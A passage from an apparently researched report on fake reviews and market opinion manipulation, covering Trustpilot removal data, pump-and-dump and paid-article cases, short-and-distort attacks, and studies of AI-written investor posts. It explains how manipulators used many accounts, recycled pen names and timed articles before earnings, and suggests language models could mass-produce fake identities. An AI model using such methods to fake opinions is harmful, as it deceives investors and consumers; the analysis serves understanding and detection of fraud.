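Trustpilot's filters could also explain the results in two ways. They may catch fake praise better than fake complaints, in which case the attacks are real but businesses may be praising themselves just as much without being detected. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Or the filters may have become stricter just after each release and removed five-star reviews that would previously have stayed up, which would raise the share of one-star reviews even if there were no attacks.

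Changes in the one-star and five-star shares allow a rough comparison between attacks and missing praise. Before the events, about 26 per cent of reviews gave one star and 63 per cent gave five, averaged over companies and days. To raise the one-star share by the observed 0.34 points, attackers would have had to add one-star reviews equal to about 0.5 per cent of the total. That would have lowered the five-star share by only 0.29 points, but it fell by 0.46. If instead about 1.2 per cent of all reviews had disappeared, all of them five-star, the five-star share would have fallen by the observed 0.46 points and the one-star share would have risen by 0.33, almost the observed 0.34.

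Missing praise therefore fits the data slightly better than added complaints do, even for the four new models alone. But the difference is within the margin of error, and the starting shares include verified reviews, so this calculation can't rule out attacks.

Lerman and colleagues doubt that the filters changed, because a site-wide change shouldn't mainly affect the smallest and largest companies. Trustpilot introduced generative AI tools for checking reviews in 2024, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. For filter changes to explain the pattern, however, the company would have had to tighten its filters within days of several releases.

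The hotel study suggests a better test. If businesses are attacking rivals, companies with close competitors should see a larger rise in one-star reviews than companies without any. Until someone checks this, the attack explanation is plausible but unproven. Even the evidence that new models changed anything comes from only four releases.

### What removal figures show

The share of reviews that Trustpilot removes as fake has risen sharply since the study period. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) and Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) report the company's figures for 2025, published in November 2026. The table combines these with earlier figures.

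| Year | Reviews submitted | Removed as fake | Share of submissions | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | not given | about 6% | about 82% |
| 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million | 7% | 90% |
| 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | 91% |

Either better detection or a rise of half in faking could explain Trustpilot's removal figures for 2024 and 2025. If 15 per cent of submissions were fake in both years and Trustpilot went from catching about half of them to nearly three quarters, the share of fakes among published reviews fell from about 8 per cent to 4.5. If Trustpilot instead caught 70 per cent of fakes in both years, faking rose by half, and the share among published reviews rose from about 3.4 per cent to 5.3.

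Better detection explains some of the earlier increase. TechInformed reports that automatic removals rose by 53 per cent in 2024 after Trustpilot improved its systems. But non-automatic removals also grew, from about 450,000 in 2024 to 700,000 in 2025. Better software can't directly explain this second increase, although more staff or better leads might.

The figures are good evidence that people try to post fakes on a large scale, unless Trustpilot deletes many honest reviews by mistake. They don't show how many fakes remain. The British consumer organisation Which? found a business with a 4.9-star score from 974 reviews, even though Trustpilot had already put a warning on its page for misleading behaviour. People who had never reviewed anything else had left 91 per cent of its five-star ratings. By comparison, more than 23 million people posted their first Trustpilot review in 2025, which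 was only about a third of the year's submissions. After the investigation, Trustpilot removed suspected fakes from the pages of the businesses involved. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined the company €4 million after examining whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputes the findings and plans to appeal.

Removal rates from different sites are not comparable. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.7 million posts. Its 1.95 per cent is far below Trustpilot's 11 per cent, but it covers only reviews that appeared and then vanished within a week, whereas Trustpilot's figure is a share of all submitted reviews. Yelp's 16 per cent is the share its software filtered out as suspicious. None of these figures is an estimate of how many reviews a language model wrote. Trustpilot warns that fakers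 are using AI to expand their operations, but its totals combine AI-written and human-written fakes.

### How readers allow for fakes

Readers know that some reviews are fake, and they can allow for it. If every hotel inflates its rating by 0.3 stars and everyone knows it, readers can subtract 0.3 and nobody is deceived. Hotels still have to pay for the fakes, because a hotel that stopped would look 0.3 stars worse than it is.

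Subtracting the average inflation from every rating works less well when some businesses fake more than others. Suppose two hotels deserve 3.0 and 4.0 stars, and only one inflates its rating, by 0.6. If the worse hotel does this, readers see 3.6 and 4.0, and the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4 stars. If the better hotel does, they see 3.0 and 4.6, which exaggerates the gap but makes the better hotel easier to spot. Subtracting the average inflation of 0.3 from both ratings doesn't change the gap in either case.

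Mayzlin's 2006 model, as Mayzlin and colleagues describe it, assumes that readers can't tell fake reviews from honest ones and try to judge a product's quality from all of them together. In the model, reviews still influence what people buy, and the makers of worse products spend more on fakes, so some buyers choose badly. The damage is smaller when more customers post honest reviews.

In the same year, Dellarocas showed that the makers of better products might post more fake reviews, in which case the fakes would help buyers. He and colleagues say this requires sales to rise faster and faster as the rating goes up, so that a product with a good rating gains more from an extra fraction of a star than a product with a poor one. That is plausible on a site where the top search results get most of the sales.

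Evidence from Amazon supports Mayzlin's model. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 per cent, and it rose most for products new to the site. The share would have risen somewhat anyway once the five-star fakes stopped arriving, but that alone can't explain why the products' average ratings ended up lower than before the sellers started buying fakes. From this, He and colleagues conclude that mostly low-quality products used fake reviews and that buyers were deceived. Some buyers may instead have given one star to punish an inflated rating, but they too must have expected something better.

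Language models make it harder to know how far to discount reviews for fakery, because the cost of faking them has fallen much more on some sites than on others. Readers may also be suspicious of the wrong reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them on online bookshops, where buyers responded less to positive reviews than to negative ones, perhaps because they suspected the praise. Distrusting praise makes sense if most fake reviews are positive, but readers who do so while believing complaints will be easier to mislead if businesses increasingly use AI to attack their rivals.

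Labeling fake reviews might help readers more than deleting them. In laboratory experiments by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, leaving fake reviews up with a label could increase people's trust in a site. Readers can then discount a particular review instead of doubting all of them, but the site has to identify the fake first.

### AI summaries of reviews

More shoppers now read a chatbot's summary of reviews instead of the reviews. Business Quarter describes research for Trustpilot that examined 804,491 AI answers about 1,926 brands. The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. A fake review that stays on Trustpilot can therefore influence people who never visit the site. In a separate survey, 88 per cent of British respondents who use AI for commercial research said they would trust an AI summary based on independent review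 platforms. Trustpilot has an obvious interest in this result, and the survey covered only people who already rely on reviews.

A few fake reviews can change a summary of a business's reviews while barely moving its average rating. Suppose a hotel has 200 reviews averaging 4.2 stars, and a rival adds five one-star fakes that all mention hidden charges. The average falls by only 0.08 stars. But honest complaints tend to be about many different things, so hidden charges may now be the most common complaint, and a summary of the hotel's weaknesses could easily mention them.

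A summary can also influence later reviews. Guests who have read about hidden charges will look more closely at the bill, and some may complain about a fee they would otherwise have ignored. The next summary then draws on more complaints, all from real guests. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found herding after artificial up votes, which gives some reason to expect this, although their down votes had no lasting effect. A review site could measure the effect by hiding the summary from a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two groups later write.

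## The record of opinion manipulation in stock markets

People who study fake reviews usually have to guess which ones are fake, but investigators have confirmed that some stock tips were fake by finding out who paid for them. Exchanges also record the time and price of every trade, so researchers can measure what a stock did before and after a tip appeared. But regulators mostly pursue schemes that moved prices a lot, so the cases they prosecute probably make manipulation look more effective than it usually is. Most of these cases also predate language models that could write a convincing article, so the record mostly covers fakes written by people.

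### A pump-and-dump from start to finish

In a pump-and-dump, someone buys a stock, raises its price with misleading claims, then sells to people who believed them. Three people in their twenties did this in November 1999 with NEI Webworld, a former printing company in Dallas. The company was in bankruptcy liquidation and had no assets, and its shares had hardly traded for weeks, according to *Arash Aziz-Golshani, Hootan Melamed & Allen Derzakharian*, a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

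Three people bought about 97 per cent of NEI's shares for between 5 and 17 cents each, as Perlman (1999) describes in *Same Scam, New Medium*. On a Friday afternoon they began opening accounts on internet message boards from public computers in a university library. They used about 50 accounts to post more than 500 messages claiming that another company was about to take over NEI. The shares had closed that Friday at 13 cents, the SEC noted. The three sold as the price rose and made about $364,000, according to Investment Executive's *SEC settles NEI Webword pump and dump scam*. The SEC announced in *Arash Aziz-Golshani et al. and Arash Molayem* (2001) that the case had ended with settlements and two prison sentences.

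This was a *Sybil attack*, in which one actor runs many accounts that the system counts as separate people. Readers saw what looked like 50 investors who had all heard the same news. Because the three owned nearly all the shares, anyone who believed the rumour had to buy from them, and even a little buying could move the price a lot. A language model would have written the messages for them, about ten per account, but they would still have had to buy the shares.

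Manipulators can inflate a company's market value by far more than they earn. The SEC (2000) charged 33 companies and people over internet pump-and-dumps that had added more than $1.7 billion to the market value of over 70 small companies. The illegal profits were more than $10 million, or roughly half a cent for each dollar of added market value. Profits were much smaller because market value counts every share at the latest price, while a manipulator can sell only some shares before the price collapses.

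Email spam provided the first good measurements of who gains and who loses from stock manipulation. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2008) studied unsolicited emails recommending stocks. Their sample had 75,415 messages about 307 stocks, most traded outside the main exchanges, according to CXO Advisory's *Spam Spasms*. Someone who bought on the day of heaviest spamming and sold two days after the spamming ended lost close to 5.5 per cent on average. For the more heavily promoted stocks, a spammer who bought the day before the emails started and sold on the heaviest day gained 4.29 per cent. Both figures exclude trading costs.

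Frieder and Zittrain explain that the spam emails attract enough buyers to keep the spammer's selling from lowering the price. Very few recipients need to respond. If one in 10,000 of a million recipients spends $1,000, that is $100,000 of buying, which is a lot for a stock that hardly trades. Spammers were sending about 100 million stock tips a week in 2006, according to Purdue News. People wrote those messages, and even crude ones attracted enough buyers.

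### The paid articles on Seeking Alpha

Seeking Alpha is a website where outside contributors, many using pen names, publish articles about stocks. It had more than nine million visitors a month in 2014. A public relations firm offered one regular contributor, Rick Pearson, money to promote certain stocks without disclosing the payment. Pearson went undercover instead, collected more than a hundred paid articles by other writers and gave the evidence to the SEC. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) describe the case in detail in *Fake News*.

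The best-documented client was Galena Biopharma, a drug company. Its promoters placed at least twelve articles while the share price rose from about $2 in summer 2013 to more than $7 in January 2014. Galena sold $32.6 million of new shares at the higher price, and seven insiders then sold more than $16 million of their own shares in under a month. In February and March 2014 journalists exposed the promotion, and Galena disclosed that the SEC was investigating it. The share price was back at $2 by the time the company settled with the SEC in December 2016.

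Galena was a real business with products in development, and financial analysts followed it. Its share price might have risen without the articles, so the whole increase can't be attributed to them. But the insiders profited from the timing.

In April 2017 the SEC (2017) announced charges against 27 companies and people over articles that promoted stocks for undisclosed pay. More than 250 articles had included a false statement that the writer wasn't being paid by the company. One writer used his own name and at least nine others, including that of an invented fund manager with almost 20 years of experience. His articles appeared to come from at least ten people but represented at most one person's opinion, which was paid for. Talking Biz News' *SEC cracks down on fake news designed to pump stock prices* reports that other paid writers called themselves Equity Options Guru and Wonderful Wizard.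 Kamilla Bjorlin, an actress with minor film roles, owned one of the promotion firms and wrote many of the articles herself.

The SEC alleged that the writers hid the payments, but not that the articles contained false statements about the companies, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In "Trolling-Type" Scheme* (2017). Kogan and colleagues go further and describe the articles in their sample as containing information that the writers knew was wrong. Either way, the opinions were fake, because readers thought that an independent investor had written them. People wrote all the articles, between about 2011 and 2014.

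### Did the articles move prices?

Kogan and colleagues obtained 171 of the paid articles, which 20 authors had written about 47 listed companies. They compared these with 334 articles that the same authors had written without payment, and with other articles on the site. In the three days after a paid article appeared, trading in the stock rose by about 50 per cent more than after an ordinary one.

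Prices rose only for very small companies, those that would be in the bottom tenth of the New York Stock Exchange by size. The 2019 version gives two sets of figures for these companies. In the introduction, the price rises by 8 per cent over six months relative to similar stocks, then loses the whole gain and is down 2.5 per cent after a year. In the main analysis, it is up 13 per cent after about 60 days and down 5 per cent after a year. For larger companies, the price began falling as soon as the article appeared. The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), also concludes that the fraudulent articles raised prices and increased trading by small investors.

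Clarke, Chen and colleagues, in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, came to a different view of the same scandal, though they agree that the fakes attracted attention. In a 2018 draft, paid articles had about 82 per cent more page views than legitimate ones, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018). Commenters couldn't tell which articles were fake, and Seeking Alpha's editors were only modestly better. But Clarke and colleagues found that trading increased less, and prices reacted less, after fake articles than after legitimate ones. They conclude that the market seems to have priced the fakes correctly.

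An article can convince commenters but have little effect on a stock's price, because the people who comment may not be the ones whose trades set the price. Two groups of researchers found different effects on price, but they used different comparisons. Kogan and colleagues tested whether the smallest companies did better after a paid article than after an unpaid one, while Clarke and colleagues compared fake and legitimate articles across their whole sample. An average across the whole sample could hide a temporary rise among the smallest companies.

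The length of the period studied also matters. A rise of 13 per cent over 60 trading days is only about 0.2 per cent a day, or 0.6 per cent in three days. Suppose a small stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The average three-day return after 171 articles would then have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a study of the first few days would probably miss the effect even if it were real.

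Over 60 days the rise is much larger, but so is the noise, and the 171 articles cover only 47 companies. If these amount to 47 independent observations, the margin of error is nearly 6 points. A rise of 13 per cent would stand out from that, but a rise of 8 per cent might be luck. After a year the margin is about 12 points, so a final loss of 5 per cent cannot be distinguished from chance. The true margins are wider still, because the small companies were only some of the 47.

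Even this doesn't settle the disagreement, because the 2018 draft found no difference from comparable stocks over long periods either. Companies that paid for articles also tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings in the same week, which may have contributed to any price increase. Paid articles clearly attracted readers, and they probably helped to raise the share prices of some very small companies for a few months, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

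### What happened to honest articles

The Galena exposure also reduced trading on honest articles. Kogan and colleagues compared the six months before February 2014 with the six months after March, so they studied the effect of the exposure rather than the 2017 charges. In the 2023 version of their paper, trading volume on all news from these sites, including legitimate news, fell by 23.5 per cent for small firms, and price volatility fell by 1.3 per cent.

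The fall extended to places where there had been little or no fraud. The 2019 version found it for articles about large companies, which the prosecuted promoters had not targeted, and for articles on the Motley Fool, a rival site that the SEC wasn't investigating. Investors reacted as strongly as before to the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, press releases and company filings, so a general loss of interest in shares is an unlikely explanation. Small investors could still have been drifting away from the two websites for some other reason.

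Comments under the articles suggest that investors discounted everything because they had learned that fakes existed but not how to recognise them. After the exposure, readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often. Over the whole period, however, these words were no more common under paid articles than under others, and readers were less likely to call the paid ones "wrong". Trading fell less for authors with many followers and a long list of earlier articles, so a track record gave some protection.

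The reaction may have been too strong. Kogan and colleagues estimate that about 2.8 per cent of Seeking Alpha's articles were fake. A reader who couldn't tell which ones were fake might reasonably have trusted each article about 3 per cent less, yet trading on small firms fell by eight times as much. Fakes were more common among articles about small firms, which would justify a larger loss of trust in those articles, and some readers had probably been trading too readily before. Still, honest writers seem to have lost a good deal of influence because of a small number of paid ones.

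### When suspicious articles appear

The days before a company reports its earnings look attractive to promoters because many investors are paying attention and the figures that could disprove a false claim haven't come out yet. Liu and Moss (2022), in *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, studied 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018, both fake and genuine. The number of fakes peaked the day before an earnings announcement, dropped sharply afterwards and was back to normal within two days. Genuine articles peaked the day after the announcement and stayed common for eight days.

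Liu and Moss also found fewer fake articles about companies that often publish forecasts and write readable annual reports. About 57 per cent of fake articles discussed accounting, compared with 88 per cent of genuine ones, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*. These findings fit the idea that false claims do best where readers have little to check them against.

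The weakness is that nobody knows whether these articles were fake. Liu and Moss used a method from Kogan and colleagues, in which software scores the wording for signs of dishonesty. Kogan and colleagues estimated that the Seeking Alpha articles it marked as fake had, on average, a 45 per cent chance of being fake.

The software may also be marking honest articles published just before earnings announcements. It treats words such as "could" and "would", and a lack of detail about time and place, as suspicious. Someone writing the day before an announcement has to speculate about the results, but can quote them a day later. Liu and Moss found the clustering only among marked articles that discussed accounting, which they take as support because readers could soon check such articles against the results. But honest earnings previews would discuss accounting too. A test on articles known to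 be paid for would be more convincing, although 171 of them may be too few.

In a 2018 article, a writer using the name Rota Fortunae alleged that Farmland Partners, a property company, might have invented 310 per cent of its 2017 earnings. The share price fell by about 40 per cent. Before the article appeared, the writer and others had bet that the price would fall. Farmland sued and won after three years in court.

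### Attacks under a pen name

Attacks like the one on Farmland reverse the pump-and-dump. The attacker bets that a stock will fall, publishes something alarming, then closes the bet before the price recovers. *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) examined 2,900 such negative articles on Seeking Alpha about medium-sized and large companies. For the 1,720 articles from 2010 to 2017 whose authors used pseudonyms, prices fell and then sharply recovered. Mitts compared them with similar attacks by authors using real names, and estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion. People wrote these articles, since language models of the time were not capable of it.

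The total averages only about $12 million per article, or 0.2 per cent of the value of a company worth $5.8 billion. Some cases were much larger. On 29 November 2016, an author called SkyTides published allegations about Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps. The shares fell about 7 per cent, from $35.21 the day before publication to $32.77 two days after it, but by 5 December they were above $35.21.

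A price that falls and recovers might only mean that an honest critic was wrong, so Mitts looked at options, contracts that let people bet on a rise (calls) or a fall (puts). The day before the Insulet article, somebody bought many puts. Across the pseudonymous attacks, trading in puts rose relative to calls around publication, then fell relative to calls from the second to the fifth day afterwards, just before prices recovered. Only the author, anyone the author had told, and possibly the site's editors knew that an article was coming.

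Mitts can't prove that the authors placed these bets, and the timing could also fit traders who knew an honest article was coming. It is harder to explain why such traders would then bet on a recovery, unless they thought the article was weak. Mitts also consults on legal disputes over such campaigns, though he has no financial interest in the cases studied.

These results differ from those of Kogan and colleagues, who found no price rise outside the smallest companies, but the articles were also very different. Shareholders can easily ignore paid praise for a company, whereas an accusation of fraud may make them sell before they investigate. Mitts's sample also consists of negative articles by pseudonymous authors, not articles proved to be false. SkyTides carefully worded its claims as "allegations" and "evidence", so they may have been literally true.

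### The reputation argument

Investors keep listening to tips even though false ones are so profitable for manipulators. Economists' standard explanation is that investors should be fairly safe, because a manipulator whose tips turn out to be wrong loses credibility, and the next tip no longer moves the price. Benabou and Laroque formalized this argument in 1992, in a model that Mitts uses.

An asset will pay either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, so without further information it costs 50 cents. An author has private information that is right with probability p. The market believes with probability h that the author is honest. A dishonest author reports the information truthfully only with probability q. After the author announces good news, the price becomes

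hp + (1 − h)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The first part covers an honest author, and the second covers a dishonest author, whose message may be true or reversed.

Suppose the information is right 80 per cent of the time, a dishonest author always reports the opposite of it, and readers start out 90 per cent sure that the author is honest. Good news then raises the price to 74 cents. A manipulator who knows the asset is worth about 20 cents can sell it for 54 cents more than it is worth. The table shows what happens as such tips prove wrong and readers update their beliefs.

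| Failed tips so far | Belief that the author is honest | Price after the next good news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $0.74 |
| 1 | 69% | $0.62 |
| 2 | 36% | $0.42 |

After two failures, good news from the author lowers the price, so a manipulator can no longer use the author to raise it. A more patient manipulator would tell the truth most of the time to keep readers' trust and lie only when a lot of money was at stake, but even this strategy limits how often anyone can cheat.

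The limit disappears if the author can start again under a new name, because that name goes back to the top row. Mitts found the suspicious pattern where pseudonymous authors had no history, or where prices hadn't reversed after their earlier articles. Once the market caught on, these authors tended to disappear. Their writing style suggests that some came back under other names.

Readers could respond by trusting every new name less, but that would also hurt honest newcomers. If there are 90 honest authors and 10 manipulators, and each manipulator uses five names in turn, only 64 per cent of the 140 new names belong to honest authors. Good news from a newcomer then raises the price from 50 cents to 59 instead of 74, so an honest newcomer loses almost two thirds of their influence.

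Investors discount anonymous writers somewhat. A Cornell study found that anonymous articles moved prices by about 0.15 percentage points less than signed ones, according to Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha*. Anonymous articles were more common before a company's managers traded its shares, which suggests that insiders wrote some of them.

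Language models could make new identities easier to use by quickly writing a history of plausible articles for each one in a different style. None of these studies can show whether manipulators now do this, because the articles they examined are too old.

### Two recent SEC cases

In December 2025 the SEC (2025) charged four investment clubs and three crypto trading platforms with taking at least $14 million from American investors. According to the SEC, the clubs advertised on social media and brought people into WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters posed as financial professionals. The fraudsters shared "supposedly AI-generated" investment tips to win members' trust, then persuaded them to put money into the platforms. No trading took place on the platforms, and members thought they were buying tokens from companies that didn't exist. Members who tried to withdraw their money had to pay further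 fees.

AI was part of the sales pitch in this case. The SEC doesn't say that a language model wrote the tips, and the fraud would have worked just as well if a person had made them up. The scheme also wasn't a pump-and-dump, because there was no real market price to move.

The SEC's January 2026 case against RB Capital Partners, a Californian investment fund, is much closer to the old pattern. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses California fund of running $26 million pump-and-dump scheme* (2026) reports the allegations, which a court has yet to decide. According to the SEC, the fund obtained more than 1.6 billion shares in Solar Integrated Roofing at an average of less than half a cent each. Its co-owner, Brett Rosen, allegedly recommended the stock on Twitter dozens of times while the fund was selling. In August 2022 he promised that the fund would not be "dumping any shares", but it allegedly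 sold at least 115,000 that same day.

The SEC also accuses Solar's chief executive of ordering a false press release about a $10 million credit line from a large bank. The share price rose by 40 per cent the next day. The allegations don't involve AI, and Rosen posted from his own account and didn't need invented investors.

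## AI-written commentary on investor forums

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many people have used language models to write about stocks. Most of this text has no known link to paid promotion or other fraud. An investor who posts an article that a chatbot wrote from their rough notes has posted a synthetic opinion, but may sincerely hold it. Such posts could still make a forum less informative if they all lean the same way or lead readers to make the same mistakes, but they could also add information by covering companies that nobody would otherwise write about.

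### Two forums with opposite rules

In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared Seeking Alpha with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with over 13 million subscribers. Seeking Alpha has more than 60 editors, who review every article before publication and ask for changes. It pays writers a fixed amount per article, plus more if many paying subscribers read it. Writers must disclose any shares they own in the companies they cover. They may use pen names, but they must tell the site who they are and may not post from several accounts. These checks can fail, as when paid promoters got articles past the editors in the early 2010s.

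On WallStreetBets, posts appear instantly, and moderators later remove some spam and abuse. Members can stay anonymous and open as many accounts as they like. They earn no money for posting, only votes and other members' admiration, often for screenshots of very risky bets.

The two forums also attract different people. Seeking Alpha's average private user is 46 and has a household income of $321,000. In a 2020 survey of WallStreetBets users, 72 per cent were under 29 and nearly half earned less than $50,000. So if AI text affects the two forums differently, editing is only one possible reason.

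### Who used AI, and when

Hirshleifer and colleagues ran 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,848 WallStreetBets posts and comments through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a language model wrote all or part of a text. GPTZero was right 98 per cent of the time in their own test, which included only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model.

On Seeking Alpha, the average estimated probability that a text was AI-written rose from nearly zero to 13.7 per cent in late 2023, then fell to about 3 per cent after the site banned AI-written articles. On WallStreetBets, it rose more slowly and reached 7.1 per cent at the end of 2024. The WallStreetBets figure excludes messages of 50 words or fewer, which make up more than nine tenths of those posted there, because the detection program can't reliably classify them.

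Seeking Alpha's writers were 22 per cent more likely to use AI when they covered a company for the first time in six months. They also used it more for companies with little news and few professional analysts. None of these factors made AI use more likely on WallStreetBets. Texts there were 44 to 55 per cent more likely to be AI-written when small investors had been buying the stock heavily in the previous three days.

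Hirshleifer and colleagues infer that people used AI to save research time on Seeking Alpha and to write more persuasively on WallStreetBets. The first inference seems sound, but the second is weaker because the timing of AI use doesn't show why people used it. Someone excited about a popular stock may use a chatbot just to write a longer post than usual.

### What followed the AI posts

| After an AI-written text, compared with a human one or with days without AI text | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
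|---|---|---|
| Stock's return over the next five trading days | Closer to the text's tone | No clear difference |
| Disagreement among commenters | 10% lower | No clear difference |
| How closely commenters' tone follows the text's | No clear difference | Two to three times as closely |
| Trading volume and volatility | No clear difference | Slightly higher |
| Odds of a lottery-like price jump within five days | 29% lower (weak evidence) | 44% higher |

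A lottery-like jump here is a day when a stock has its best return in 21 trading days and that return is among the top tenth of all stocks' best returns.

Hirshleifer and colleagues measured tone by counting positive and negative words. On Seeking Alpha, a one-standard-deviation more bullish tone predicted a five-day return 0.35 percentage points higher for an AI article than for a human one. The gain didn't reverse the following week, as it probably would have if the articles had only caused a brief rush of buying.

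Part of that difference arises because human writers' bullish articles preceded returns that were about 0.15 points lower. If the two figures are on the same scale, the gain after the AI articles was only about 0.2 points. Buying and then selling one of these stocks cost about 0.4 per cent on average, so readers couldn't have profited from the pattern. It suggests only that the articles contained some accurate information.

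An earlier draft, *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that AI text did not predict future returns on either forum. It tested whole days on which a stock had AI articles, while the later version tested individual articles. Both results could be correct, but the later finding deserves less confidence because it appears in only one of two reasonable tests.

It is unclear whether AI posts on WallStreetBets caused the volatility and price jumps that followed them. The posts tended to come after a surge of buying, which can itself cause both. The researchers controlled for the stock's return and volatility over the past month, but not for the surge. Human posts did not predict the jumps, which is some evidence that AI posts contributed to them, although people may have used AI mainly for the most volatile stocks. On Seeking Alpha, lottery-like jumps were rarer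 after AI articles, but they were also 31 per cent rarer after human articles, so the calmer prices there cannot be attributed to AI.

### Seeking Alpha's ban

Better evidence of cause comes from Seeking Alpha's 2023 ban on AI writing, because the site imposed it on everyone. *Generative AI Use by Capital Market Information Intermediaries* (2026), by Bradshaw, Ma and colleagues, used the ban in a study of about 76,000 articles, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*. By the study's measure, AI-assisted articles rose from 1.6 per cent of the total to 13.5 per cent, then fell steeply after the site declared AI writing equivalent to plagiarism.

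Writers who adopted AI published 33.1 per cent more articles than those who didn't. The pattern reversed sharply after the ban, which suggests that AI had raised their output, and that the difference wasn't just due to prolific writers being keener on new tools.

Readers responded less to AI-assisted articles than to human-written ones. Trading in a stock rose by 15.6 per cent from the ten minutes before a human-written article appeared to the ten minutes after, compared with 8.0 per cent for an AI-assisted article. AI-assisted articles also moved prices less and drew fewer comments, and the editors picked fewer of them as favourites. Reactions were stronger to writers with at least 18 months' experience on the site than to those who had joined just after ChatGPT's release.

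Even so, the market as a whole seems to have benefited. At the peak of AI use, the share of companies that Seeking Alpha's writers covered rose from about 40 to 47 per cent, mainly because they wrote about small companies that others had neglected. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, improved by 5 to 6 per cent, and prices reflected news faster.

More articles alone can't explain that gain, because if a writer publishes 33 per cent more articles but each gets about half the usual reaction, the total reaction falls by about a third. The mix of companies covered also changed. A mediocre article about a small manufacturer may be the only one available, while a tenth opinion about Apple adds very little if it repeats the other nine.

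The ban is weaker evidence about coverage than about output, because share prices and investors' interests also changed during 2023. The case would be strongest if the newly covered companies lost their added coverage and liquidity after the ban.

### Weak first reactions and later gains

Bradshaw and colleagues call AI articles less informative because traders react to them less. Hirshleifer and colleagues think AI articles on the same site do contain information, because prices later move in the direction of the articles' tone. Both conclusions can hold if readers underrate AI articles.

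Suppose a human-written article and an AI-written article each contain news that should raise a company's share price by 1 per cent. Traders trust the human article, so the price rises by 0.8 per cent at once and 0.2 per cent over the next week. They doubt the AI article, so the price rises by 0.4 per cent at once and 0.6 per cent later. The AI article better predicts later returns because the first reaction to it was weaker, even though both articles contain the same news.

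A strong first reaction to an article is also a poor measure of how informative it is, since paid promotions on Seeking Alpha raised trading more than ordinary articles did. In the newer data, bullish articles by human writers preceded slightly lower returns, which is consistent with traders overreacting at first.

Peng and colleagues found that when a stock had an AI article on Seeking Alpha, its return that day matched the tone of the coverage almost four times as strongly. This doesn't fit well with Bradshaw and colleagues' finding that AI articles moved prices less. But a whole day's return includes the hours before publication, so the match may partly reflect news that investors already had. Measuring the return from just before publication to a week afterwards would include both the first reaction and any later movement, and would show whether AI or human articles contained more information.

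### Less disagreement

When commenters agree more after reading an AI-written article, it may have cleared up a real uncertainty, or they may have adopted the same mistake. The spread of their opinions can't distinguish these cases. For a large crowd, the expected variance of opinions is σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of each person's error and ρ is the correlation between errors. It can fall by the same amount whether individual errors get smaller or become more alike.

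The table shows both ways to reduce the spread by 10 per cent, starting from σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1 and assuming no shared bias.

| | Before | People become more accurate | People's errors become more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each person's error, σ² | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Error correlation, ρ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Spread of opinions | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Squared error of a large crowd's average | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

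The crowd's squared error falls by a fifth in one case and nearly triples in the other, but readers of the comments would see the same growing agreement in both.

Some evidence from Seeking Alpha suggests that investors understood a stock better when an AI article covered it. In the five days after an AI article, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by about 5 per cent, which usually means that dealers are less worried about trading with someone who knows more. Small investors' purchases also predicted returns better on days with AI articles. Neither finding shows that the commenters understood the stock better.

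Disagreement may have fallen without any commenters changing their minds. AI articles on Seeking Alpha drew 6 to 7 per cent fewer comments, and if some people who would have objected didn't comment, the remaining comments would look more united. The fall in disagreement also varies between versions of the study. The July 2025 draft reported a fall of about 10 per cent on both forums, while the December version found this only on Seeking Alpha. The abstract of Hirshleifer and colleagues' 2026 version doesn't include it among the Seeking Alpha results. A direct test would be whether the average comment predicts returns better under AI articles than under human ones.

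Commenters on WallStreetBets followed the tone of AI posts two to three times as closely as that of human posts, but they hardly followed human posts at all. They followed AI posts about as closely as Seeking Alpha's commenters follow any article, though the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable. Unlike Seeking Alpha's articles, WallStreetBets posts reach readers without anyone checking them first.

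### Three models with one opinion

Investors who use different chatbots may still get the same advice. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. All three made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. After a recent rise in the market, 97.0 per cent of these cases were unanimous Buys, compared with 95.6 per cent after a fall.

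Zhang counted a call as correct if the stock moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next month. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent opinions. Their majority vote was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the average model. If three equally accurate models had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time.

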